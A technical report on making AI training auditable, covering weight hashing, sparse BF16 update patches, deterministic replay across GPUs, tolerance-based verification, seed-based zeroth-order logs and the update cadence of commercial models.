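A processor core with built-in SHA instructions typically hashes one or two gigabytes per second, and older cores are slower. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe PULSE, a system that sends new weights from the machines that train a model to the machines that run it. They report that checking the digest of a 14 GB model took 0.8 seconds, or 17.5 GB per second. They don't give the number of cores, but one core could hardly have reached that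 speed.

| Data hashed (BF16) | Size | One core at 1 GB/s | At PULSE's 17.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.2-1B | 11.3 MB | 0.011 s | 0.0006 s |
| All weights of Llama-3.2-1B | 2.47 GB | 2.5 s | 0.14 s |
| All weights of a 405-billion-weight model | 810 GB | 13.5 min | 46 s |

An adapter step in the Sydney experiments took about 0.06 seconds without logging. A full-parameter step would take longer, but a provider that paused for 2.5 seconds after each step to hash the model would still spend most of its time hashing.

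Multiplying the group's logging time by 220 gives an unreliable estimate of this slowdown. Computing digests took about 3.3 milliseconds per step, so the result would be 0.7 seconds. But *AuditableLLM* defines the digest as a hash of the delta without stating how many bytes the software hashed. Hashing all 11.3 MB in 3.3 milliseconds would require a speed of 3.4 GB per second, or twice that if the delta was in 32-bit numbers. This is fast for one laptop core, so the digests may have covered less than the whole adapter.

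Computing a digest of the delta also takes more memory than computing a digest of the new weights. To compute the delta, the provider must keep the old weights until the new ones are ready, which means holding a second copy of the model.

### Splitting the work

Each stage of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so multiple cores can't split the work of hashing one long input. To use many cores, the provider has to hash the weights in pieces and then hash the list of hashes, as AFTUNE does.

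If the provider splits the 405-billion-weight model into 1,024 pieces of about 0.79 GB and hashes each on its own core at 1 GB per second, all the cores finish in 0.8 seconds instead of the 13.5 minutes one core would take. The list of 1,024 digests is only 32 kilobytes and takes almost no time to hash. With 16,384 pieces and as many cores, the time falls to about 0.05 seconds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a training step for a model of this size takes about a second. The provider can also copy the weights and hash the copy while the next step runs.

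Splitting the work doesn't reduce the total hashing. One digest of this model still takes 810 core-seconds, so a run of 100,000 steps would need about 22,500 core-hours, which is a small amount of computing for a run of this size.

The provider and the auditor must split the weights into the same pieces, because identical weights split differently give a different final digest. If the pieces matched how the model is divided among machines, the digest would change whenever the provider changed the number of machines. The log format should therefore fix the order of the weights and the size of the pieces. PULSE fixes the order and hashes the raw BF16 bits, so that different hardware gives the same digest.

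With these precautions, hashing the whole model at every step of full-parameter training is practical, but storing the weights is harder. A full copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB, so saving one at every step of a 400-step training round would take 5.6 TB.

### Why most stored weights stay the same

Full-parameter training may change every weight, but most of the changes can be too small to appear in the model that people use. Providers commonly keep two versions of the weights during training. The optimiser updates a more precise 32-bit version (FP32), which the provider rounds to BF16 for the forward and backward passes. The BF16 version also generates text. If an update is too small to change a weight's BF16 value, that weight stays the same in the model that people use.

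The size of the rounding steps depends on the size of the weight. BF16 stores seven bits after the leading 1, so it divides the range between consecutive powers of two into 128 equal gaps. For a weight whose size |*w*| lies between 2*ᵉ* and 2*ᵉ*⁺¹, each gap is 2*ᵉ*⁻⁷ wide. A weight that starts exactly on a storable value must move half a gap, or 2*ᵉ*⁻⁸, before it rounds to the next one. This distance is between |*w*|/512 and |*w*|/256. Miahi and Belilovsky use |*w*|/256 as a working threshold.

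For example, a weight of about 0.01 might have the BF16 value 0.01001. The next BF16 value up is 0.01007, and the halfway point between them is 0.01004. A weight that starts at exactly 0.01001 must therefore rise by about 0.00003 before its BF16 version changes.

Adam-type optimisers such as AdamW usually move a weight by much less than this in one step. The update is roughly η*m*/√*v*, and when the gradient is steady, *m* and √*v* are about equal, so the weight moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. At that rate, the example weight needs about ten steps in the same direction to reach the halfway point. They also prove an upper limit on a single update:

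|Δ*w*| ≤ η√((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂))

With PyTorch's default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the limit is 10η, or 0.00003, which is still just short of the halfway point in the example.

A weight is likely to change in one step only if it is smaller than about 256η, which is 0.00077 at this learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that 94.8–97.6% of the weights in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were larger than this. The median weight was between 0.0098 and 0.0177.

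They then trained these models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems for 400 steps with four random seeds. On average, each step left about 99% of the BF16 weights unchanged. This share varied little during training, with a standard deviation of 0.2–0.4 percentage points, and was lowest, at about 98%, while the learning rate was still rising. About 99% of the gradient entries were non-zero, so the gradients themselves were not sparse.

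The FP32 weights accumulate small changes, so the rounding threshold explains only part of the result. In a run with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that kept FP32 weights, fewer than 0.6% of the BF16 weights changed at each step. If each weight had kept moving in one direction by η per step, a weight of median size would have reached a new BF16 value about once every 40 steps, or 2.5% of the time, and smaller weights more often. Most weights must therefore have moved by less than η or gone back and forth. Miahi and Belilovsky mention gradients that change sign as one cause. The share of changed weights is thus hard to predict from the learning rate alone.

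### Recording only the changed weights

A provider can use this pattern to make a sparse patch, which lists the positions of the changed weights and their new values. PULSE compares the new BF16 weights bit by bit with a saved copy of the old ones and sorts the changed positions. It then stores the distance from each position to the next, because small numbers compress better. For example, positions 1,000, 1,140 and 1,205 become 1,000, 140 and 65. Finally, a general-purpose program compresses the whole patch.

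The receiver rebuilds the new version by overwriting the old values at the listed positions. Because the patches store new values instead of differences, the receiver does no addition that could introduce rounding errors, and the result stays exact after any number of patches. Each patch also includes a SHA-256 digest of the complete expected weights. In the group's tests, every reconstruction matched its digest.

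In a live test over the public internet, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, patches for 7-billion-weight models averaged 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the 14 GB model. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the average reduction across the models was 79 times, which would mean patches of about 180 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky use 140 MB as a reference figure for a model of this size. With 140 MB patches, the 400-step round needs 56 GB of patches and one 14 GB checkpoint, or 70 GB in total, instead of 5.6 TB for full copies. Over 50 such rounds, the patches would total 2.8 TB, compared with 280 TB for full copies.

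These savings make full-parameter training much easier to log. For Llama-3.2-1B, a 79-fold reduction would give a patch of about 31 MB, less than three times the size of the rank-8 adapter, even though the model has 220 times as many weights. The same method doesn't help with adapters. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *SparseRL-Sync* that nearly every adapter weight changes at each step, so their system sends adapters whole.

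An auditor who wants the version from step 400 would have to start from the initial checkpoint and apply all 400 patches. With PULSE, decompressing and applying one patch takes about 0.9 seconds, so applying them all would take about six minutes. Saving a full checkpoint every 50 steps, as PULSE does, reduces the wait to under a minute. The provider would then keep eight checkpoints and the patches, which total 168 GB.

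Patches can also reduce the amount of hashing. If the log contains a digest of the starting weights and of every patch, these digests identify every later version, because applying a patch is deterministic. One core can hash a 140 MB patch in about 0.14 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for the full model. The provider should still hash the complete weights at each release, so that a customer with a copy of the model can check it without the patches.

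A provider that hashes the weights in pieces can't save much time by skipping pieces that haven't changed, because the changes are scattered throughout the model. Hu and colleagues found that at each update more than 94% of a model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its weights) contained at least one changed value. If 0.6% of the weights change and the changes are evenly spread, even a piece of 1,000 weights has about a 0.2% chance of staying the same.

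Anyone with the starting weights and all the patches can reconstruct the finished model, so a provider with private weights would put only the patch digests in the log and keep the patches for an audit or a court order.

### Larger models and a different way to find the changes

Hu and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for larger models and other kinds of reinforcement learning. In five training setups with a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, 99.30% to 99.40% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from one update to the next. More than 99.4% of the FP32 weights changed in the same updates, which confirms that rounding hides most of the changes. When they trained models with 8, 106 and 671 billion weights, at least 98% of the BF16 weights in each model stayed the same from the first update on.

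The share of weights that change depends heavily on the number format. In BF16, 0.61% of the weights changed, compared with 2.43% in FP16, another 16-bit format that has finer steps for weights of ordinary size. Only 0.07% changed in the coarser 8-bit format FP8. A provider that serves an 8-bit model could therefore log much smaller patches, but they would describe only the 8-bit version.

*SparseRL-Sync* also gives a formula for the size of a patch. In uncompressed form, each changed weight needs four bytes for its position and two for its value. A full copy needs two bytes for every weight. If a fraction ρ of the weights changes, the patch is smaller than a full copy by a factor of

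2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ)

Storing distances between positions and compressing the values reduces the six bytes to about 3.2. The patch is then about 1/100 the size of a full copy when ρ = 0.62%, the measured average for the 30-billion-weight model.

Patches still grow with the model. For the 671-billion-weight model, Hu and colleagues estimate an uncompressed patch at 31 GB and a full copy at 1,342 GB. A thousand such patches would take up 31 TB, which is large but probably affordable for an organisation that can train a model of that size.

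Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report smaller savings in *AREAL-DTE*. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion weights on four tasks, and fewer than 2% of the BF16 weights changed between versions. For the larger model, compressed patches were 2.53–2.87 GB, on average 16 times smaller than a compressed full copy of about 44.5 GB. The savings are smaller than in the other two papers partly because Peng, Zhang and colleagues compared the patches with a compressed copy. The uncompressed model would be around 61 GB.

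| System | Model | BF16 weights changed | Patch | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 7 billion weights | about 1% | 108–180 MB | 14 GB |
| AREAL-DTE | 30 billion weights | under 2% | 2.5–2.9 GB, compressed | 44.5 GB, compressed |
| SparseRL-Sync | 671 billion weights | about 0.8% | 31 GB, uncompressed (estimate) | 1,342 GB |

AREAL-DTE also finds the changed weights without keeping a copy of the old ones. It works backwards from the new FP32 weights and the optimiser's running averages:

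θₜ₋₁ = (θₜ + η*m̂*/(√*v̂* + ε)) / (1 − ηλ)

Here *m̂* and *v̂* are the averages after AdamW's early-training correction, λ sets how much AdamW shrinks the weights at each step, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With training and text generation in one cluster, AREAL-DTE needed about 15 GB of ordinary memory for the 30-billion-weight model, whereas PULSE needed 137–142 GB.

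This saving is risky for an audit log. The formula is exact on paper, but computers round intermediate results, so Peng and colleagues don't claim that it recovers the old FP32 weights bit for bit. If a recovered weight falls on the wrong side of a halfway point, the software could leave a real change out of the patch. An auditor would notice that the rebuilt weights didn't match a digest of the complete model, but by then the old weights would be gone. A provider that wants a dependable record should compare against a saved copy, as PULSE does.

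The formula also can't replace a stored history, because it goes back only one step. To go back another, the provider would need the earlier running averages, which it can't recover without the gradient from the step it has just undone.

### From data transfer to an audit log

All three systems are meant to keep copies of a model up to date across a network, and some of their design choices don't suit an audit. To save space, PULSE keeps only the latest 100 patches and ten full checkpoints, plus any older checkpoint that those patches still need, and deletes the rest. The data it keeps takes up about 151 GB for a 7-billion-weight model. A provider that used PULSE for its log would have to turn off this deletion or archive the old patches.

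AREAL-DTE doesn't publish a new version if no BF16 weight has changed. The machines that generate text don't need one, but the log should still contain a record of that step for auditors, even if its patch is empty, because the FP32 weights and the optimiser state have changed and will affect later updates.

Like an adapter file, a sparse patch shows an auditor what changed but not how the provider produced the change.

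### Where the savings shrink

The evidence so far comes from reinforcement learning, where learning rates are low. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so providers have a practical reason to keep rates low enough that few BF16 weights change. Continual learning often involves supervised fine-tuning on example answers or continued pre-training on new text, and both can use much higher rates. None of the three papers reports how many weights change per step in either kind of training.

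The threshold of 256η gives a rough idea of how many weights could change in a single step. Supervised fine-tuning of all the weights typically uses a learning rate of around 2 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the threshold to about 0.005, half the size of the median weight in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Only about 5% of that model's weights were below the threshold at the rate used for reinforcement learning, so a much larger share could change at this higher rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, a common rate for pre-training, the threshold is 0.077, which is larger than at least 95% of the weights in each of the five models. Nearly every weight could then change at each step, although the actual share would again depend on how steady the gradients are.

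If more than a third of the weights change, an uncompressed patch is larger than a full copy, because the patch needs six bytes for each changed weight and a full copy needs two bytes for every weight. Compressing the patch to 3.2 bytes per changed weight raises this threshold to about 63%, or somewhat less if the provider compresses full copies too. A provider should therefore measure how many weights change in its own training before it plans its storage. The analysis assumes Adam or a close relative, and Miahi and Belilovsky warn that it may not hold for other optimisers such as Muon.

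An update that covers more steps changes more weights. In the 400-step experiments, more than 98% of the BF16 weights were unchanged after eight steps, and more than 97% after 32. Earlier work cited in the paper compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 5–30% of the weights had changed. At those rates, a single patch for a whole training round would still be smaller than a full copy, but at 30% the saving would be slight without compression.

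### Weights for serving and state for replay

A log of BF16 patches is enough to rebuild any version that customers used, but not to repeat the training, because each update depends on the FP32 weights and the optimiser state, which the patches leave out.

Suppose one FP32 weight is 0.010012 and another is 0.010039. Both round to 0.01001 in BF16, so they look the same in the patches. If the next step adds 0.000003 to each, the first becomes 0.010015 and keeps its BF16 value. The second becomes 0.010042, which is past the halfway point to the next BF16 value, so it rounds to 0.01007. An auditor who started from the BF16 value could not tell whether the step should change it.

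To replay a step with AdamW, the auditor needs the FP32 weight and two FP32 running averages, at four bytes each. Together they take up 12 bytes per weight, six times the size of the BF16 version. A full training state takes up 84 GB for a model with 7 billion weights and 4.86 TB for one with 405 billion. Sparse patches save little space, since Hu and colleagues found that almost all the FP32 weights change at every update.

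The table shows what a provider would store for the 400-step round with 7 billion weights, using 140 MB patches.

| What the provider keeps | Storage | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| One BF16 checkpoint and 400 patches | 70 GB | Rebuild any version |
| Eight BF16 checkpoints and 400 patches | 168 GB | Rebuild any version in under a minute |
| Eight full training states and 400 patches | 728 GB | Rebuild any version and replay from every 50th step |
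| A full BF16 copy at every step | 5.6 TB | Load any version directly |
| A full training state at every step | 33.6 TB | Replay any step directly |

Saving eight full training states along with the patches looks like the best compromise for a provider that expects replay audits. The auditor could load the state from step 100, repeat the next 50 steps, and compare the BF16 weights with the record after each one. If the results diverged, the auditor would know roughly where but could not be sure of the exact step, because a small difference in the FP32 weights may take several steps to appear in BF16. Adding a digest of the full training state to each record would identify the step if the replay is exact. Each digest would take up only 32 bytes, but the provider would have to hash 84 GB at every step, which takes 84 seconds on one core and less than a tenth of a second on 1,024.

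The table leaves out the batches and settings that a replay also needs, and the activations and gradients that AFTUNE stores. A provider could save space by keeping full training states less often, but the auditor would then have to replay longer stretches. At the extreme, the provider could keep only the starting state and the recipe for every step, and rebuild everything else on request, provided training gives exactly the same result each time.

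## Whether an update can be reproduced exactly

A provider can log recipes instead of weights only if rerunning a recipe matches the original result bit for bit, because a digest shows whether two results differ but not by how much. A rerun can produce a different result even with the same code, data and random seed.

### Why the order of addition matters

Processors round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813 (shortened here) and 0.2.

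| Order of addition | Total in FP32 | Total rounded to FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.162813) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.162813 | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The FP32 totals differ by about two millionths. One lies exactly halfway between two FP16 values and rounds down, while the other lies just above and rounds up, which makes the gap about 8,000 times wider. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the FP32 totals also differ, but both round to the same FP16 number. Rounding to a coarser format therefore hides most small differences and occasionally magnifies one.

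Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms, often thousands in a language model. A graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among many threads and then combines their partial sums. GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, so the software splits the sums differently on each. Memory delays can also change the order in which the threads run.

A difference in one sum slightly changes a gradient, which changes the weights, which changes every gradient in the next step. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but runs on different types diverged further as training went on.

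The differences can be large enough for users to notice. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight model in BF16 varied by up to nine percentage points when the same weights were run with different GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes.

### A 32-byte record

On a single GPU with fixed software, these problems are manageable. X recorded training so that it could be repeated bit for bit, using one record for each microbatch. (A GPU often can't process a whole batch at once, so it works through smaller pieces, the microbatches, and adds up their gradients before the optimiser takes one step.) Each record takes up 32 bytes:

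| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the sample identifiers | 8 | Check that the list of examples and their order are right |
| Random seed | 8 | Repeat any random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Set the optimiser to the same rate |
| Optimiser step number | 4 | Show which step the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Check the size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an optimiser step |
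| Checksum | 4 | Detect accidental damage to the record |

An auditor can't tell from the tag which examples the model trained on, so a separate file lists their identifiers in order. The auditor also needs the data, the starting checkpoint and a full description of the software and hardware. X's software resets the random-number generators before every microbatch and turns off a feature that chooses the fastest routine while the program runs.

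The largest test continued the training of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, for 1,266 optimiser steps on one A100 GPU. The replay matched all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model's state, as well as the optimiser state. The 20,256 records took up 648 KB and the list of identifiers took up 3.5 MB, which together is 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint with its optimiser state.

For a million microbatches, the records would take up 32 MB. In X's experiments, the identifiers added about 171 bytes per microbatch when each microbatch held one example and about 352 bytes when each held eight, so the whole log would come to roughly 200–380 MB. At 16 microbatches per step, as in the Pythia 2.8B test, it would cover 62,500 optimiser steps. A single full training state for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 84 GB, over 200 times as much.

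The saving in storage costs time later. Replaying the Pythia 2.8B run took 3,192 seconds, and the original had taken 3,183.

This format also needs strengthening before an auditor could rely on it against a dishonest provider. Anyone who edits a record can recalculate its checksum, and X warns that the 8-byte tag is not a secure fingerprint. X also computes SHA-256 digests of the complete files, but the provider would have to anchor those digests. Adding the previous record's 32-byte digest to each record would turn the log into a hash chain and double its size to 64 MB per million records. The log should also include digests of the training state at regular intervals, so that the auditor has something to compare the replay with.

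### Replaying without deleted examples

To handle deletion requests, X's system goes back to a checkpoint from before the deleted examples first appeared and repeats the training from there. It replaces each deleted example with dummy text that has zero weight. The loss must be a sum over examples, because with an average, removing one example would change how much the others count. The system skips any step with no examples left, because AdamW would otherwise still change the model's weights.

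For Pythia 2.8B, X deleted a random 5% of the examples (1,013) and compared the replay with a separate run that followed the same deletion rule. The two matched exactly, but they shared most of their code, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the shared code.

The replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original training, because scattered examples nearly always include one from close to the start. If *m* deleted examples fall at random positions in a single pass through the data, the share of the run that the provider must repeat is on average about

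*m* / (*m* + 1)

even with a checkpoint at the ideal point. For one example that is 50%, for 20 it is 95.2%, and for 1,013 it is 99.9%. Deletions are cheaper when the examples all come from late in the run. In a test with a smaller model, the provider had to repeat only 40.8% of the steps to remove a group of late examples.

In continual learning, removing records used only in the latest round takes fairly little compute. But if the provider reused a document in later rounds, the replay has to start from the round where it first appeared, which may be many rounds ago. X tested only one deletion request at a time. The replay for a second request would have to start from the history that the first one produced, so the log would need to record that history too.

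The list of identifiers stays in the log after the examples are deleted. If an identifier reveals who a person is, keeping it may defeat the purpose of the deletion. X suggests replacing identifiers with coded ones that only the holder of a key can link to a person.

### Training on many GPUs

X's exact replays all ran on one GPU. Larger models need many GPUs, so numbers must be added across GPUs as well as within each one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose proof system depends on exact repetition, measured how much making training repeatable slowed a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. They used FSDP, in which each GPU stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest as needed. To make the training repeatable, they fixed the choice of matrix routines, the order in which the GPUs combined their gradients, and the order of additions in the attention calculation.

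| Text length (tokens) | Normal step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention, where the GPU must add partial gradients in a fixed order instead of as they become ready. Matrix multiplication contributed about 0.8%, and communication between the GPUs contributed almost nothing. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, though this figure seems to cover only the attention calculation, not a whole training step. *DASH* made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast by reordering the work.

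Tensor parallelism, which splits single matrices among GPUs, is harder to reproduce exactly. Each GPU computes part of a layer's result, and the GPUs then add the parts together in an operation called allreduce. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' tests, the fast version of allreduce inside one machine stopped giving repeatable results above 128 MB of data. Two other settings gave repeatable results but reduced communication speed by 64% and 89%.

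The group estimates that the better of these settings could make each step take 6–10% longer. Much of that delay might disappear in practice, because GPUs can communicate while they compute. As a long-term solution, the group proposes a custom allreduce that always adds in the same order, but it has not built one yet. Other ways of dividing the work cause fewer reproducibility problems. In pipeline parallelism, for example, each machine handles a set of layers and passes its results to the next, so there are no sums to reorder.

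*DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. This suggests that a provider can repeat even very large training runs on its own machines. To repeat a run, an auditor would need the same arrangement of GPUs, so the recipe has to include the type and number of GPUs, how they divide the model, the order in which they combine their results, and the software versions.

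Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because the model generates its own training text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation in generated text to batch size. A server's software may group the additions differently when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The lab wrote routines that keep the grouping fixed. These routines produced identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut this loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

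*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that keeps the order of additions the same regardless of how many GPUs a matrix is split across. The method is meant to make the system that generates text and the system that trains the model produce bit-for-bit identical results. If a provider instead stored the generated text with the rest of the training data, an auditor could replay the updates but could not confirm that the text came from the model.

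### Matching results on different hardware

An outside auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the provider. Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by having both parties compute in a more precise format than the model needs and round each layer's output. If both calculate in 64-bit and round to 32-bit, differences between GPUs normally affect only the digits that rounding removes.

Rounding fails to make the provider's and auditor's results match when their values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the provider gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001. The provider rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the provider records that it rounded down, and the auditor uses that record to round down too.

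The auditor can't copy every rounding direction the provider used. If the provider computes 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who computes 2.9999 and also rounds down gets 2. The provider therefore records a direction only for values far enough from the nearest storable number, and marks the others to be ignored.

With this method, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. The provider's training took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's 1.3–1.7 times. For GPT-2, the compressed rounding log took up about 20 MB per step. The fine-tuning run used 1.1 million tokens at 512 per step, so the complete log would be about 43 GB. The auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded directions per step, but the provider can't tell in advance which ones.

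A dishonest provider could choose the rounding direction for those few values. With *n* of them, it could choose among 2*ⁿ* possible models. All of these would come from the agreed data and settings, though, so Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that a provider could insert a particular backdoor this way.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) avoids the need for rounding logs by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Threads can compute different entries of a matrix product in parallel, but the additions within each entry happen one after another. The paper's software library, RepOps, applies this idea to all the operations that Llama models need.

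How much RepOps slows training depends heavily on the hardware. Training a 1-billion-weight Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. These figures compare RepOps with ordinary FP32 training, so a provider that normally trains in BF16 would probably see a larger slowdown. RepOps supports only FP32 and one GPU for each party, which rules out most large-scale training for now.

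Exact repetition also makes disputes much easier to settle. If two parties run the same training and get different weights, *Verde* finds the error in four steps:

1. Both parties send digests of their checkpoints to a referee, who finds the first pair that differ.
2. The parties repeat the stretch of training just before that point, with more frequent checkpoints, until they find the exact step where they diverged.
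3. They send digests of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. If the parties agree on what went into the operation but not on the result, the referee repeats that single operation to see who is right.

If the parties divide each disputed stretch into *N* parts, the share of the training they must repeat is at most

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1)

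With *N* = 20, that is about 5.3%. The referee doesn't need to run the model. However, the method needs at least one honest party, because if both parties agreed on a false result, there would be no dispute to settle.

More recent work aims at the same goal with faster software or coarser number formats. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from a model's linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) on three generations of Nvidia GPU, but it did not test training. *CertiSum* (2026) claims bit-for-bit identical training in a 4-bit format across different hardware platforms and ways of dividing the model. If others confirm this, auditors would no longer need a copy of the provider's cluster.

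### What a tolerance leaves undecided

Auditors can avoid all this work by accepting small differences. In AFTUNE, where training runs on GPUs and a TEE replays parts of it, Jin and colleagues require exact matches only for stored data. For the recomputed weights W′, they measure the error relative to the recorded weights W and accept the result if

‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖ ≤ τ

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers and τ is the tolerance. In their tests, the error grew as a block covered more layers or more steps. The larger blocks that reduce storage and slowdown therefore need a looser tolerance.

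Tolerating small differences between a logged update and its replay is safe only if harmful changes are larger than the tolerance. Jin and colleagues tried to alter the weights just enough to plant a backdoor or change particular answers. Successful attacks needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the errors from honest replays, so a tolerance set between the two would catch these attacks.

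They had less success checking the activations of a model answering questions in BF16. Changes large enough to alter the answer were often about the same size as ordinary rounding errors, so no tolerance could reliably separate them. Switching to FP32 made the rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the group recommends it as the minimum precision for checking answers.

A tolerance also lets small changes add up. Each replay starts from the provider's own recorded weights, so a change that passed in one block becomes part of the starting point for the next. If the tolerance were 0.1% and a provider moved the weights by that much in the same direction in each of 100 blocks, the total change could reach about 10% even though every block passed. Ordinary rounding errors would be less likely to all go in the same direction, but an auditor who looked at one block at a time could not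 distinguish them from deliberate changes. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which forgers used this kind of leeway to defeat *Proof-of-Learning*.

If the audit allows a tolerance, the recipe also can't replace the weights in the log. The auditor's replay produces a slightly different model with a different digest, so the provider has to keep the recorded weights for comparison. Even AFTUNE needs exact repetition to rebuild a state between checkpoints, so the provider puts any layer without a deterministic routine in its own block and saves that layer's state at every block boundary.

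### Recording a step as a seed and one number

Another way to shrink the record is to change how the model learns. MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), changes every weight but doesn't use a backward pass. It belongs to a family of techniques known as zeroth-order training, which use only the value of the loss. At each step, a random seed generates a list *z* with one random number for every weight. The software measures the loss after moving the weights θ slightly along *z*, and again after moving them the same distance the other way:

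*g* = (L(θ + ε*z*) − L(θ − ε*z*)) / 2ε

Here L is the loss on the current batch, ε is a small constant, and *g* is a single number that shows how steeply the loss rises along *z*. The update is then

θ ← θ − η*gz*

Anyone with the seed can generate *z* again, so the log needs only the seed, *g* and the learning rate η. The seed takes 8 bytes and the others take 4 each, so each step takes 16 bytes regardless of model size. A log of 20,000 steps would be 320 KB, whereas a single sparse patch for a 7-billion-weight model was about 140 MB.

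An auditor can rebuild the weights from this log without the training data and without running the model, but needs the same random-number generator and rounding. Each weight is updated separately, so the rebuild involves no long sums whose order could vary between GPUs. MeZO saves memory by moving the weights back and forth in place, which can leave small rounding errors, so an exact rebuild has to repeat those movements too. To check that the logged *g* is correct, the auditor still needs the batch and two forward passes, but has only one number to compare.

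Each MeZO step teaches the model very little, because a random direction captures on average only 1/*d* of the gradient's squared length, where *d* is the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues argue that MeZO can still fine-tune a pre-trained model because the model needs to change in relatively few directions. Their main experiments ran for 20,000 steps, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needed. With a 13-billion-weight model, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks and used as little as one-twelfth of the memory. It is a plausible choice for small updates to a finished model, but not for teaching it large amounts of new text.

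FedKSeed, a later method by Qin and colleagues (2023), shrinks the record further by generating every direction from a fixed set of a few thousand seeds. The software can then add up the movements along each direction and store one total per seed. Together, the totals take less than 18 kilobytes however long the training lasts. They describe the final change to the weights but not the order of the steps, so an auditor who wants the model's history still needs a record of each step.

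## How update frequency affects the log

Most providers change their models a few times a year, but some now do it several times a day. The more often a model changes, the more records the provider has to keep and the smaller the share of them an auditor can check.

### How often providers change their models

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and its *ChatGPT Release Notes* add GPT-6.1 Terra in October. OpenAI also updates models without renaming them, as it did with GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February, GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May.

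A model's name therefore doesn't reliably identify its weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that developers could use the February update under the label "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", which presumably refers to whichever version is newest. A bank that logged only this label could not tell later which version had advised a customer. Two names can also refer to the same model. According to OpenAI, o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 but runs for longer before answering.

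Some changes that users notice don't involve the weights. In January 2026, OpenAI altered the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). That month it also shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, cutting one setting by mistake and restoring it on 4 February. A log of weight changes would miss these changes, so Ojewale and colleagues want prompts and other settings to have version numbers in the same audit trail.

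The log must also show when a provider goes back to an older version. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring tools detected more flagged content. After a rollback, the same weights can appear twice in the history, and an auditor needs the dates to tell the two periods apart.

Most model providers release a named model every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025). Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Tab model much more often. The model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The paper reports that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

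Cursor's training method requires this short cycle. It rewards suggestions that users accept and penalises those they reject, but it works only with suggestions from the model being trained. Once a training step changes the weights, the existing suggestions are out of date, and Cursor has to release the new version to collect new ones.

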